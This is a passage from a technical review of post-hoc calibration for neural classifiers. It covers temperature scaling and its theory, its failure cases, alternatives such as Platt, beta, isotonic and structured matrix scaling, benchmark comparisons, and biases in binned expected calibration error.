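The accounts disagree most about how network size affects calibration. More capacity makes it easier to fit the training set, which makes overconfidence worse, but it can also narrow the gap between training and test error, which reduces overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro note that in theoretical studies of logistic regression, calibration does not steadily improve or worsen as the number of parameters grows relative to the data. Tao and colleagues also found no consistent trend with size in their CIFAR-10 networks.

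### Calibration and class separation are best at different epochs

Guo and colleagues described their training curves as a trade, in which the network gains accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that much of this loss is recoverable. They split the expected NLL into a calibration error and a refinement error, as statisticians had long done for the Brier score, and define the parts by what a correction of the outputs could achieve:

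refinement error = the lowest expected NLL that any relabelling of the classifier's probabilities can reach

calibration error = the expected NLL − the refinement error

In the margin example, the best relabelling gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and yields an NLL of 0.325, which is the refinement error at both margins. Doubling the margin from 2 to 4 therefore increases only the calibration error, from 0.002 to 0.093, and a correction can remove that error.

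Berta and colleagues applied temperature scaling after every training epoch and used the resulting NLL to estimate the refinement error. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the calibration and refinement errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the total NLL was lowest at an epoch that minimized neither. The refinement error was lowest at a later epoch, when the raw validation NLL had already risen but the NLL after temperature scaling was lower. This explains how accuracy could improve in the 2017 curves while NLL got worse. The network was still getting better at separating the classes, but its logits were growing faster than its accuracy justified.

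The estimate isn't exact, because temperature scaling is only one kind of relabelling, and any miscalibration it cannot remove counts as refinement error. But the practical prediction was correct in tests with two network designs on three image datasets. When Berta and colleagues stopped training at the epoch with the lowest NLL after temperature scaling, the scaled networks generally had a lower test NLL than networks stopped at the lowest raw NLL and then scaled. The difficulty Mukhoti and colleagues found with early stopping is therefore much smaller if the network is corrected afterwards.

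Berta and colleagues also analyzed a simple model in which the separation is exact. Two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and a linear classifier with weights w passes w·x through a sigmoid. Its confidence level is the size of w relative to the spread of the classes. Its expertise level, a, measures how closely the direction of w matches that of the best possible weights. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and the refinement error also depends only on a. The classifier is calibrated exactly when its confidence level equals its expertise level.

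For an error rate of 10%, a is about 2.56. If training enlarges the weights until the confidence level is 5.12, the error rate stays at 10% and the classifier separates the classes just as well, but it is overconfident. Halving the weights restores calibration completely. The training objective doesn't ensure that the two levels reach their best values together.

Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in logistic regression, using theoretical formulas for the case of many features. When most features were about equally informative, calibration usually reached its best point before class separation did as the decay was weakened. They saw the same order in image classification. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, as may happen in genomics, class separation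 reached its best point first, and a model stopped there would presumably still be underconfident. Stopping by refinement error and then rescaling lowered the theoretical NLL by up to 25%. In real networks, the way calibration error changed during training also depended on the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularization, so the late rise in overconfidence seen on CIFAR is not a fixed stage of training.

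## How temperature scaling works

If training leaves a network's logits too large for its accuracy, dividing them all by the right number should bring its confidence back into line. Temperature scaling does this in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on the calibration set and store each example's logits and true class.
3. Find the temperature T > 0 at which softmax(logits / T) has the lowest average NLL on the stored examples.
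4. Divide the logits of every new input by T before applying the softmax.

Suppose a network produces the logits 4, 2 and 0 for an image:

| T | Logits after division | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures lower the confidence, which is the correction an overconfident network needs, and lower temperatures raise it. As T grows, all K probabilities approach 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. The order of the classes is the same at every temperature, so the predicted class and the network's accuracy don't change.

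However, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. At T = 2 these become 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order. This cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that any reduction in expected NLL in the two-class case comes entirely from better calibration.

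Temperature scaling also works without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) fitted every method to probabilities in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, because many models supply only probabilities. Softmax can round very confident predictions to exactly 1, which loses information. But where the researchers also had logits, working from probabilities was never significantly worse.

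### Fitting the temperature

The fit is easiest to analyse in terms of β = 1/T. For one calibration example with true class y,

NLL(β) = log[exp(βz_1) + … + exp(βz_K)] − βz_y

The last term is linear in β. The first term is convex, because its second derivative is the variance of the logits when the class is drawn from softmax(βz), and a variance is never negative. The NLL is therefore convex in β, and so is its average over the calibration set, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimizer, which took a fraction of a second.

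Mattei and Loureiro show what the solution matches. At the minimum the slope of the average NLL is zero, and this happens exactly when

average of −log p(true class) = average of −Σ p_k log p_k

where p denotes the probabilities after scaling. The left side is the observed NLL. The right side is the average entropy of the probabilities, which is the NLL that would result if they were correct. Fitting T therefore makes the loss that the probabilities imply equal to the loss that actually occurs.

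In the earlier two-class example with a margin of 4 and 90% accuracy, the network's confidence implied an average loss of 0.09, but the actual loss was 0.42. At T = 4 / log 9 ≈ 1.82, both losses become 0.325.

Guo and colleagues tracked the fitted temperature during training on CIFAR-100. It rose throughout, while the entropy of the raw probabilities fell. This fits the explanation that the logits keep growing after the network has learned its training set.

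### Why division is a natural correction

Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, so maximizing it amounts to claiming as little as the known facts allow. They considered every possible way of assigning probabilities to the classes of the calibration examples and imposed one requirement besides the usual rules of probability:

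average logit of the true class = average of Σ q_k z_k

Here q_k is the probability assigned to class k. To maximize the entropy under this constraint, we introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each q_k to zero. This gives log q_k = λz_k + c, where c is a constant for each example. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, q = softmax(λz), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/λ. The constraint also holds at the minimum of the NLL, so minimizing the NLL gives the same temperature.

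Mattei and Loureiro give a second characterization, for a single input. Among all distributions q with a chosen entropy, the closest to the network's probabilities p is p at some temperature, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k), measures closeness. For example, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36. The closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which is the original at T = 2.7. The result assumes that one class is strictly the most probable and that no class has zero probability. Versions of it date back to at least 1978.

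Both characterizations explain why dividing the logits is a conservative way to change the uncertainty, but neither guarantees that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove a theorem about more general corrections, in which each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset, or Wz + b. If such a correction never changes which classes come top, whatever the logits, it must be temperature scaling. When all the logits are zero, all classes tie, and they still tie after the correction only if every offset is the same. Similar tests with a few logits set to 1 and the rest to 0 show that

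W = βI + 1αᵀ, with β > 0

The first part multiplies every logit by β. The second adds the same amount to all of them, which doesn't change the softmax output. Any linear method with more freedom must therefore change the predicted class for some logits, though it may not do so on a particular dataset. A more flexible correction that always preserves predictions has to be nonlinear, for example one that uses a second network to set the temperature for each input.

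### Cox's test and the name "temperature"

In Cox's 1958 test, calibrated forecasts should give β = 1. If β is above 1, the forecasts have the right general pattern but do "not vary enough", which is now called underconfidence. If β is below 1, they vary "too much", which is now called overconfidence. According to Mattei and Loureiro, medical researchers still use versions of the test to check models that predict patients' outcomes.

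The name comes from statistical physics. A system in thermal equilibrium occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), so heating it spreads the probability over more states. Treating each class as a state with energy −z_k gives the softmax with temperature. Machine-learning researchers already used a temperature when training small networks to match the outputs of large ones, and it is also a common setting in text generation.

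### Results on the networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their 19 combinations of dataset and network. The table shows eight of them.

| Dataset | Network (layers) | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet (110) | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet (5) | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (110) | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
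| ImageNet | ResNet (152) | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| Birds | ResNet (50) | 9.19% | 1.85% | 0.979 | 0.879 |
| Cars | ResNet (50) | 4.30% | 2.35% | 0.549 | 0.531 |
| 20 News | Averaging network (3) | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Reuters | Averaging network (3) | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

Temperature scaling helped most where the original error was largest. It also widened the ResNet's lead over LeNet in NLL on CIFAR-100 from 0.17 to 0.61. The ResNet's overconfidence had hidden much of its advantage in separating classes.

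Temperature scaling reduced ECE on every dataset except Reuters, where the model was already well calibrated. ECE rose slightly on Reuters, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the data split or the choice of bins could be the cause. NLL on Reuters improved slightly.

The largest gap in any bin usually shrank too. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 it fell from 35.5 to 4.7 percentage points. On the five-class film reviews it rose from 28 to 45 points, although Guo and colleagues consider this measure poorly suited to small test sets.

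Guo and colleagues were more surprised that methods with extra parameters did no better on images. One such method, vector scaling, fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.32%, almost the same as temperature scaling did, and its fitted multipliers were nearly equal. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that a single number describes most of it.

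The experiments support this conclusion for the confidence in the predicted class when the test data resemble the calibration data. They provide weaker evidence about the other probabilities, which ECE ignores, and about differences between classes, which it averages together. Such differences are also hard to detect with a small calibration set, and CIFAR-100 has only about 50 calibration images per class. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues note that miscalibration can be more complex than confidence being uniformly too high or too low. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why such a simple method works so well.

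### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Minimizing NLL is not the only way to choose T. Clarté and colleagues propose expectation consistency, which chooses the temperature at which

average confidence on the calibration set = accuracy on the calibration set

As T rises from zero, average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K, while accuracy stays fixed. If accuracy lies between those limits, exactly one temperature makes average confidence equal to accuracy, and repeatedly halving the search interval finds it. Clarté and colleagues justify this rule by noting that the average confidence of ideal Bayesian predictions equals their expected accuracy.

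On real images, the two rules gave nearly the same result. For a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, NLL gave a temperature of 1.78 and reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0%, while expectation consistency gave 1.86 and reduced it to 2.5%. Neither temperature was close to the one with the lowest ECE. For the 19-layer VGG network mentioned earlier, the temperatures were 2.14 and 2.28, and the ECE fell to 5.3% and 4.8%, respectively. Clarté and colleagues do not recommend tuning T for ECE, because ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

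The rules differed more on synthetic data, where Clarté and colleagues fitted logistic regression to labels generated from known probability curves. When the labels followed a logistic curve, expectation consistency lowered the ECE by only about 0.01 percentage points more than temperature scaling did. When the true probability was 0.5 over a middle range and jumped to 0 or 1 outside it, the two methods' temperatures differed by about 30% with 20 examples per feature. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every synthetic setting they tried. They explain that fitting T by NLL assumes the labels follow a softmax of the scaled logits, which is not true of the step-shaped curve.

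The advantage is not universal, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions. Consider again the 100 predictions from the opening example, in the version where the 60 made at 0.95 and the 40 made at 0.65 are both right 80% of the time. Suppose that there are two classes. The first group needs T = 2.12 and the second needs T = 0.45, so no single temperature corrects both:

| Rule | T | Confidence in the two groups | ECE |
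|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.150 |
| Expectation consistency | 1.22 | 0.92 and 0.62 | 0.141 |
| Lowest NLL | 1.85 | 0.83 and 0.58 | 0.105 |

Expectation consistency makes average confidence exactly 0.80 here but barely improves calibration. Minimizing NLL improves calibration more overall, but it increases the second group's underconfidence from 15 to 22 points.

### Where a single temperature fails

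The fit fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Lowering T then always reduces the NLL, so the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. Expectation consistency has the same problem, since it has to match an accuracy of 100%. Full confidence is correct if the input determines the class and the network has learned the rule perfectly. More often, the calibration set is too small. A network with a 2% error rate has a 36% chance of classifying 50 random examples without a mistake.

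Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to require T to be at least 1, which prevents scaling from raising confidence but also from correcting an underconfident network. The other is a form of Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count to every outcome so that none has zero probability.

A single temperature cannot correct errors that depend on the kind of input, even with ample calibration data. Suppose a network is given equal numbers of daytime and night-time photographs and assigns them all a margin of 4, and so a confidence of 0.98. It is right on 98% of the daytime photographs and 82% of the night-time ones. The fitted temperature of 1.82 lowers the confidence on every photograph to 0.90. The pooled ECE is then zero, but the network is overconfident by 8 points at night and underconfident by 8 points in daytime, where it had been well calibrated. The same happens when miscalibration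 differs between classes.

Temperature scaling also leaves a two-class probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a consistent bias towards one class. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset to the logit. In tests on nine datasets, *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and another method with an offset reduced the calibration error of language models' stated confidence more than temperature scaling did. However, these two methods tended to compress the scores into a narrow range, while temperature scaling kept them spread out.

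Even simple data can require more than one number. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier with logit ℓ. By Bayes' rule, the correct logit is

aℓ² + bℓ + c

The squared term disappears if ℓ has the same spread in both classes. The constant disappears too if the classes are also equally common and their average logits are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Temperature scaling is exact only when both terms disappear, in which case T = 1/b.

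### The limit for overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that for some networks even the best possible temperature leaves a large error. They study classes whose input ranges overlap. Their simplest example has k classes arranged in pairs along a line. Each class covers an interval of length 1, and the second interval in a pair starts a distance α after the first. The two intervals overlap over a length of 1 − α, where each class has a true probability of one half.

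The proof assumes that the network fits every training example confidently, gives the wrong classes there roughly similar logits, and changes its score for the labelled class little in the neighbourhood of many examples. In the overlap, such a network is confident in whichever class a nearby training example happened to have, although the other class is just as likely. Chidambaram and Ge show that, with high probability over the training data,

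average divergence from the true probabilities ≥ constant × (1 − α − 1/k) × log k

This holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses T.

A simplified case with 100 classes shows why. Suppose the network gives one of the two possible classes a high logit and the other 99 classes a logit of zero. The best temperature for such inputs lowers the top probability to 0.5, which is correct. But the remaining 0.5 is spread over 99 classes, so the other possible class gets about 0.005 instead of 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities is ½ log 99, or 2.3. Giving all classes equal probability would give 3.9. Both numbers grow in proportion to log k, and in this sense Chidambaram and Ge call temperature scaling asymptotically no better than random. Confidence in the top class is perfectly calibrated, so ECE would not reveal the failure.

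Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They trained a 50-layer network on two normally distributed classes in 300 dimensions and reported that the NLL after temperature scaling rose from 0.26 to 4.30 as the overlap increased. On any two-class data, a very high temperature gives both classes a probability near 0.5 and so an NLL near log 2, or 0.69, so the temperature that produced 4.30 must have been far from the best one. The same is true of their result on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, where the reported NLL of 5.50 exceeds the 4.61 of a uniform guess.

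How far the theorem applies to real networks depends largely on the logits of the wrong classes. On the CIFAR-10 training images, Chidambaram and Ge measured an average of 14.6 for the top logit and 0.4 for the second-highest. This supports the assumption of a confident fit but does not establish that the remaining logits are similar. If a network gives a plausible second class a clearly higher logit than the implausible ones, a higher temperature moves more of the probability to that class, and the error can be much smaller than in the theorem.

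## Other ways to correct a trained network's confidence

Other post-hoc methods can correct errors that a single temperature cannot, such as a bias towards one class, but they must estimate more parameters from the same calibration set. Most of them can also change the predicted class, and therefore the network's accuracy.

### Curves for two classes

With two classes, a correction is a curve that turns the network's probability p for class 1 into a new probability q. Let ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)), and let σ be the sigmoid. Temperature scaling is then q = σ(ℓ/T). Platt scaling adds an offset:

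q = σ(aℓ + b)

Platt scaling replaces a two-class model's probability p with σ(aℓ + b), where ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)). Fitting a and b takes little data. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the curve crosses 0.5 at p = 0.35, so every case with p between 0.35 and 0.5 switches from class 0 to class 1. Some software, including scikit-learn, applies the curve to p instead of ℓ. That version changes the probabilities of even a well-calibrated model, because no a and b make σ(ap + b) equal to p everywhere. *CalArena* (Berta et al.) found that on 13 two-class image problems, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.034 when applied to ℓ, but by only 0.011 when applied to p.

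Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach proposed in 2017, fits three numbers:

q = σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c)

Beta calibration models the network's probabilities within each class with a distribution from the beta family, a flexible set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. It replaces a probability p with one whose log-odds are a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c, where a, b and c are fitted. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on the original log-odds ℓ, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every probability unchanged. If a and b differ, the method can correct probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1. Quadratic scaling, which adds a term in ℓ² to Platt scaling, also fits three numbers.

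Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into M bins by p and replaces every p in a bin with the fraction of the bin's examples that belong to class 1. It assumes no formula for the correction. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of examples. Each bin needs enough examples to estimate its fraction. If the true frequency in a bin is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.08 with 25 examples and 0.02 with 400, so accurate estimates for ten bins require thousands of examples. Binning also discards information, since all predictions in a bin end up with the same probability.

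Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It finds the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease as p rises, and the number of steps grows with the complexity of the data. Suppose four calibration examples, in order of increasing p, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. One weakness is that a fitted probability can be exactly 0, as it is here, which makes the NLL infinite if the event then occurs.

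Two variants of isotonic regression soften its steps. Centred isotonic regression draws straight lines between the middles of the steps. Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for every new case, once with the case added to the calibration set as class 0 and once as class 1. It then combines the two results, p₀ and p₁, into p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is never exactly 0 or 1 because the new case counts once as each class.

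Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) comes from the 2015 paper that Guo and colleagues credit for the ECE. It averages the results of many binning schemes, giving more weight to those that explain the calibration data better. Guo and colleagues found that it took about a thousand times as long as temperature scaling.

A spline is a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, so a correction fitted with one has no steps. One version fits the correction directly and penalizes its curvature. Gupta and colleagues proposed another in 2021. Their method sorts the calibration examples by p and defines h(t) as the fraction of all examples that belong to class 1 and lie in the lowest share t of the ranking. The slope of h at any point in the ranking is the frequency of class 1 among examples with the p at that point. Because h is a running total, it is much smoother than the raw outcomes, so the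 method fits a spline to h and takes the spline's derivative.

All these curves can move a probability across 0.5, and so can change the predicted class.

### From two classes to many

The usual way to extend a two-class correction to K classes is one-versus-rest. The analyst fits a separate correction for each class against all the others, applies all K corrections to a new input and divides each result by their sum. Because the corrections are fitted independently, the class with the highest probability before correction may not have the highest afterward.

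Other methods correct all the classes together. Zhang, Kailkhura and Han's ensemble temperature scaling, from their 2020 paper *Mix-n-Match*, mixes three sets of probabilities:

q = w₁ softmax(z/T) + w₂ softmax(z) + w₃/K

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so there are three free parameters, including T. The last term gives every class a minimum probability of w₃/K. The first two terms rank the classes in the same order, and the third treats them equally, so the predicted class stays the same.

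Vector scaling replaces each logit z_k with a_k z_k + b_k. Matrix scaling uses softmax(Wz + b) with a full K × K matrix W, so every old logit can affect every new one. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares this to adding another fully connected layer, with the same risk of overfitting. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the same form but uses log-probabilities instead of logits. It also penalizes the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of W, which carry the influence of one class on another.

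The temperature can also depend on the input. Mattei and Loureiro cite several papers, including Joy et al. (2023), that use a second network's output as the temperature. In the earlier example of daytime and night-time photographs, such a network could learn a temperature of about 1.03 for day and 2.64 for night. The other methods here could not do this, because they use only the classifier's outputs, and the classifier gave both kinds of photograph the same margin.

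| Method | Fitted numbers for K classes | For 100 classes | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | No |
| Platt scaling, one-versus-rest | 2K | 200 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 | Yes |
| Histogram binning, ten bins, one-versus-rest | 10K | 1,000 | Yes |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | Set by the data | Varies | Yes |
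| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 10,100 | Yes |
| Temperature from a second network | That network's weights | Varies | No |

### The cost of flexibility in 2017

Guo and colleagues tried five of these alternatives, applying binning methods and isotonic regression one-versus-rest. The table gives ECE followed by classification error for three of their networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet (110) | CIFAR-100, ResNet (110) | ImageNet, ResNet (152) |
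|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% / 6.2% | 16.53% / 27.8% | 5.48% / 22.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.83% / 6.2% | 1.26% / 27.8% | 1.86% / 22.3% |
| Vector scaling | 0.88% / 6.4% | 1.32% / 27.8% | 2.23% / 22.6% |
| Matrix scaling | 1.00% / 6.4% | 25.49% / 38.8% | Did not converge |
| Histogram binning | 0.58% / 6.5% | 2.66% / 34.8% | 4.36% / 48.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.81% / 6.4% | 4.99% / 28.4% | 4.77% / 22.9% |
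| BBQ | 0.54% / 6.3% | 5.46% / 28.6% | 3.56% / 47.6% |

With ten classes, every method worked. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling fitted 110 parameters and gave the ResNet a slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling (0.205 against 0.210). On CIFAR-100, it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, and ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5% and error from 28% to 39%. Matrix scaling had overfitted its calibration set, much as the network had overfitted its training set. On Birds, with 200 classes and 2,897 calibration images, it raised ECE from 9% to 21%.

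Histogram binning failed differently, lowering the ECE a little on ImageNet but more than doubling the error. The error probably rose because the method merges very different scores. With 25,000 calibration images and 1,000 classes, each class has about 25 images. If ten bins hold 2,500 images each, the top bin for "goldfish" contains nearly all the goldfish and about 2,475 other images. Every image in that bin then gets a goldfish probability near 0.01 before normalization, whether the network had given it 0.95 or 0.05. Many classes end up nearly tied, and chance differences in the counts decide which comes first. *CalArena*'s results fit this explanation. On 520 tabular problems with more than two classes, histogram binning lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points with equal-count bins, but by only 0.2 with equal-width bins.

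Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks in Guo and colleagues' table, although they wrote that it outperformed all other methods on the image tasks. Histogram binning, BBQ or vector scaling did better on the other five, usually by a small margin. Later work tested their prediction that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set "even when applying regularization".

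### Matrix scaling with structured penalties

Berta and colleagues argue that matrix scaling failed for lack of the right regularization. Their structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling, so that the penalties act equally on confident and unconfident networks. It then computes new logits from the scaled ones as Wz + b, where

W = I + diag(v) + M

Here I is the identity matrix, v adjusts each class's own multiplier, and M, which has zeros on its diagonal, holds the effects of one class on another. Fitting minimizes the NLL on the calibration set plus a separate penalty on the size of v, M and b. The weight of each penalty is

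λ × (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ

where n is the number of calibration examples and λ, ρ and τ are preset positive constants. For 100 classes, v and b have 100 parameters each and M has 9,900, so the penalty on M is much heavier unless its λ is smaller. When data are scarce, the penalties push v, M and b towards zero, which leaves plain temperature scaling. As n grows, the penalties fade and the method can use its full flexibility. Structured vector scaling is the same method without M.

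The main test used stored predictions from seven kinds of model on 65 tabular datasets with more than two classes. Each dataset was split three ways, which gave 1,365 experiments. Berta and colleagues used one default set of penalties throughout. They also tested image networks. The table shows the change in test loss, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Tabular, Brier | Tabular, NLL | CIFAR-100 ResNet (110), NLL | CIFAR-100 LeNet, NLL | ImageNet ResNet (152), NLL |
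|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.015 | −0.602 | −0.134 | −0.047 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0032 | −0.005 | −0.598 | −0.266 | −0.015 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0034 | −0.017 | −0.608 | −0.219 | −0.049 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.064 | +35.4 | +8.2 | – |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.009 | +0.400 | +0.166 | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.021 | −0.608 | −0.273 | – |

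On the tabular data, structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score nearly twice as much as temperature scaling did. In a test that ranked the methods by NLL on each of the 65 datasets, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every other method, while temperature scaling did not differ significantly from no correction.

More flexible methods have a much smaller advantage over a single temperature for deep image networks. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the temperature alone achieved 99% of the improvement in NLL. This supports the 2017 claim that the miscalibration of such networks is mostly one-dimensional. LeNet is an exception, since full flexibility doubled its improvement.

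In this comparison, Dirichlet calibration ran with a fixed penalty, although its inventors recommend tuning it for each dataset, so it might have done better with more computing time. The original temperature-scaling code from 2017 often failed to reach the best temperature. It made the average Brier score worse by 0.011 in these tests, while a correct implementation improved the score. Guo and colleagues fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it, but earlier comparisons that used the code may have understated how well temperature scaling works.

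### Large comparisons

*CalArena* extends the comparison to dozens of methods. Its main measure is a win rate, the share of competing methods, including no correction, that a method beats on the test Brier score. A correction cannot lower the refinement error, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration, and a method that blurs useful distinctions gets a worse score. Ranking by ECE would have produced a very different order. On 832 two-class tabular problems, histogram binning with equal-count bins reduced ECE the most but had the worst Brier score.

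For two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on ℓ and beta calibration had the best average win rates, and the curvature-penalized spline came fourth. Correction helped image networks more than older kinds of tabular model. On image networks, the best method won over 80% of its comparisons, while the uncorrected networks won under 20%. The best methods won about 60% on the older tabular models, compared with about 50% for the uncorrected models.

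Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared five methods on 21 kinds of classifier, using only two-class tabular problems. Venn–Abers prediction reduced NLL by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in half. In *CalArena*, however, Venn–Abers prediction barely improved on uncorrected tabular models. The choice of loss may explain part of the difference, because Venn–Abers prediction ranked higher in *CalArena* by NLL than by Brier score.

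The strongest classifiers in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, such as the boosted-tree program CatBoost, seldom improved after correction and sometimes got worse. The correction may not be the only cause, because setting aside data for calibration also left the corrected models with less training data. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

On problems with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate in *CalArena*, followed by structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling. Berta and colleagues developed both the winning method and the benchmark, but they published the code and stored predictions, so others can repeat the comparison. Unpenalized matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration did little better than a single temperature, even though they fit as many parameters as structured matrix scaling.

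The number of parameters matters less than how the method constrains them. Smooth correction curves worked better than step functions, and drawing lines between the steps of isotonic regression improved it. Berta and colleagues also trained general-purpose boosted trees to correct probabilities, but methods designed for the task usually worked better. The trees improved when the researchers made them shallower and required the corrected probabilities to rise with the original ones.

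The number of classes also affects whether extra flexibility helps. One-versus-rest splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on datasets with three classes, but lost their lead when the comparison included datasets with four or more. Simpler methods did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Berta and colleagues did not try structured matrix scaling there because they considered fitting its roughly one million parameters too slow. Ensemble temperature scaling, which has three parameters, won nearly all its comparisons on ImageNet. Every one-versus-rest method except Platt scaling made the predictions worse, and Platt scaling did worse than a single temperature.

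## How expected calibration error is estimated and where the estimate fails

The ECE computed from a test set is an estimate of a true quantity, which compares accuracy with confidence at every exact level of confidence:

true ECE = average of |P(correct | confidence) − confidence|

Expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all the inputs the classifier could receive. Estimates from bins can be too low because averaging within a bin can hide miscalibration, or too high because chance variation in a bin with few examples can look like miscalibration.

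### Miscalibration that cancels within a bin

Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.08 in both groups, so the true ECE is 0.08. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the estimated ECE is zero. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the two groups, and the estimate is 0.08.

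*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A classifier makes 450 predictions at 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. The true ECE is 0.465, but the estimate with ten bins is 0.003.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error, because the absolute value of an average gap is at most the average of the absolute gaps. They also showed that for any choice of bins, some data distribution gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

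*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* tested for error hidden by coarse bins in a 16-layer VGG network for ImageNet, corrected with Platt scaling on 20,000 images. The study set equal-count bins on another 5,000 images and measured the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy on 25,000 more. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with finer bins. It rose similarly on CIFAR-10, and also when measured with the ordinary ECE. But finer bins hold fewer images, which by itself raises an uncorrected estimate, so a rise with the number of bins indicates hidden miscalibration only if it exceeds the sampling error.

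### Apparent miscalibration from small samples

Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin of n predictions, all with confidence p. The accuracy in the bin varies by chance around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so the expected gap is above zero:

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in a bin of n predictions is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the confidence and the factor 0.8 is √(2/π), from the normal approximation. At p = 0.8, the gap is about 0.064 with 25 predictions and 0.006 with 2,500. On a small test set, a classifier with no calibration error can therefore have an estimated ECE of 6%.

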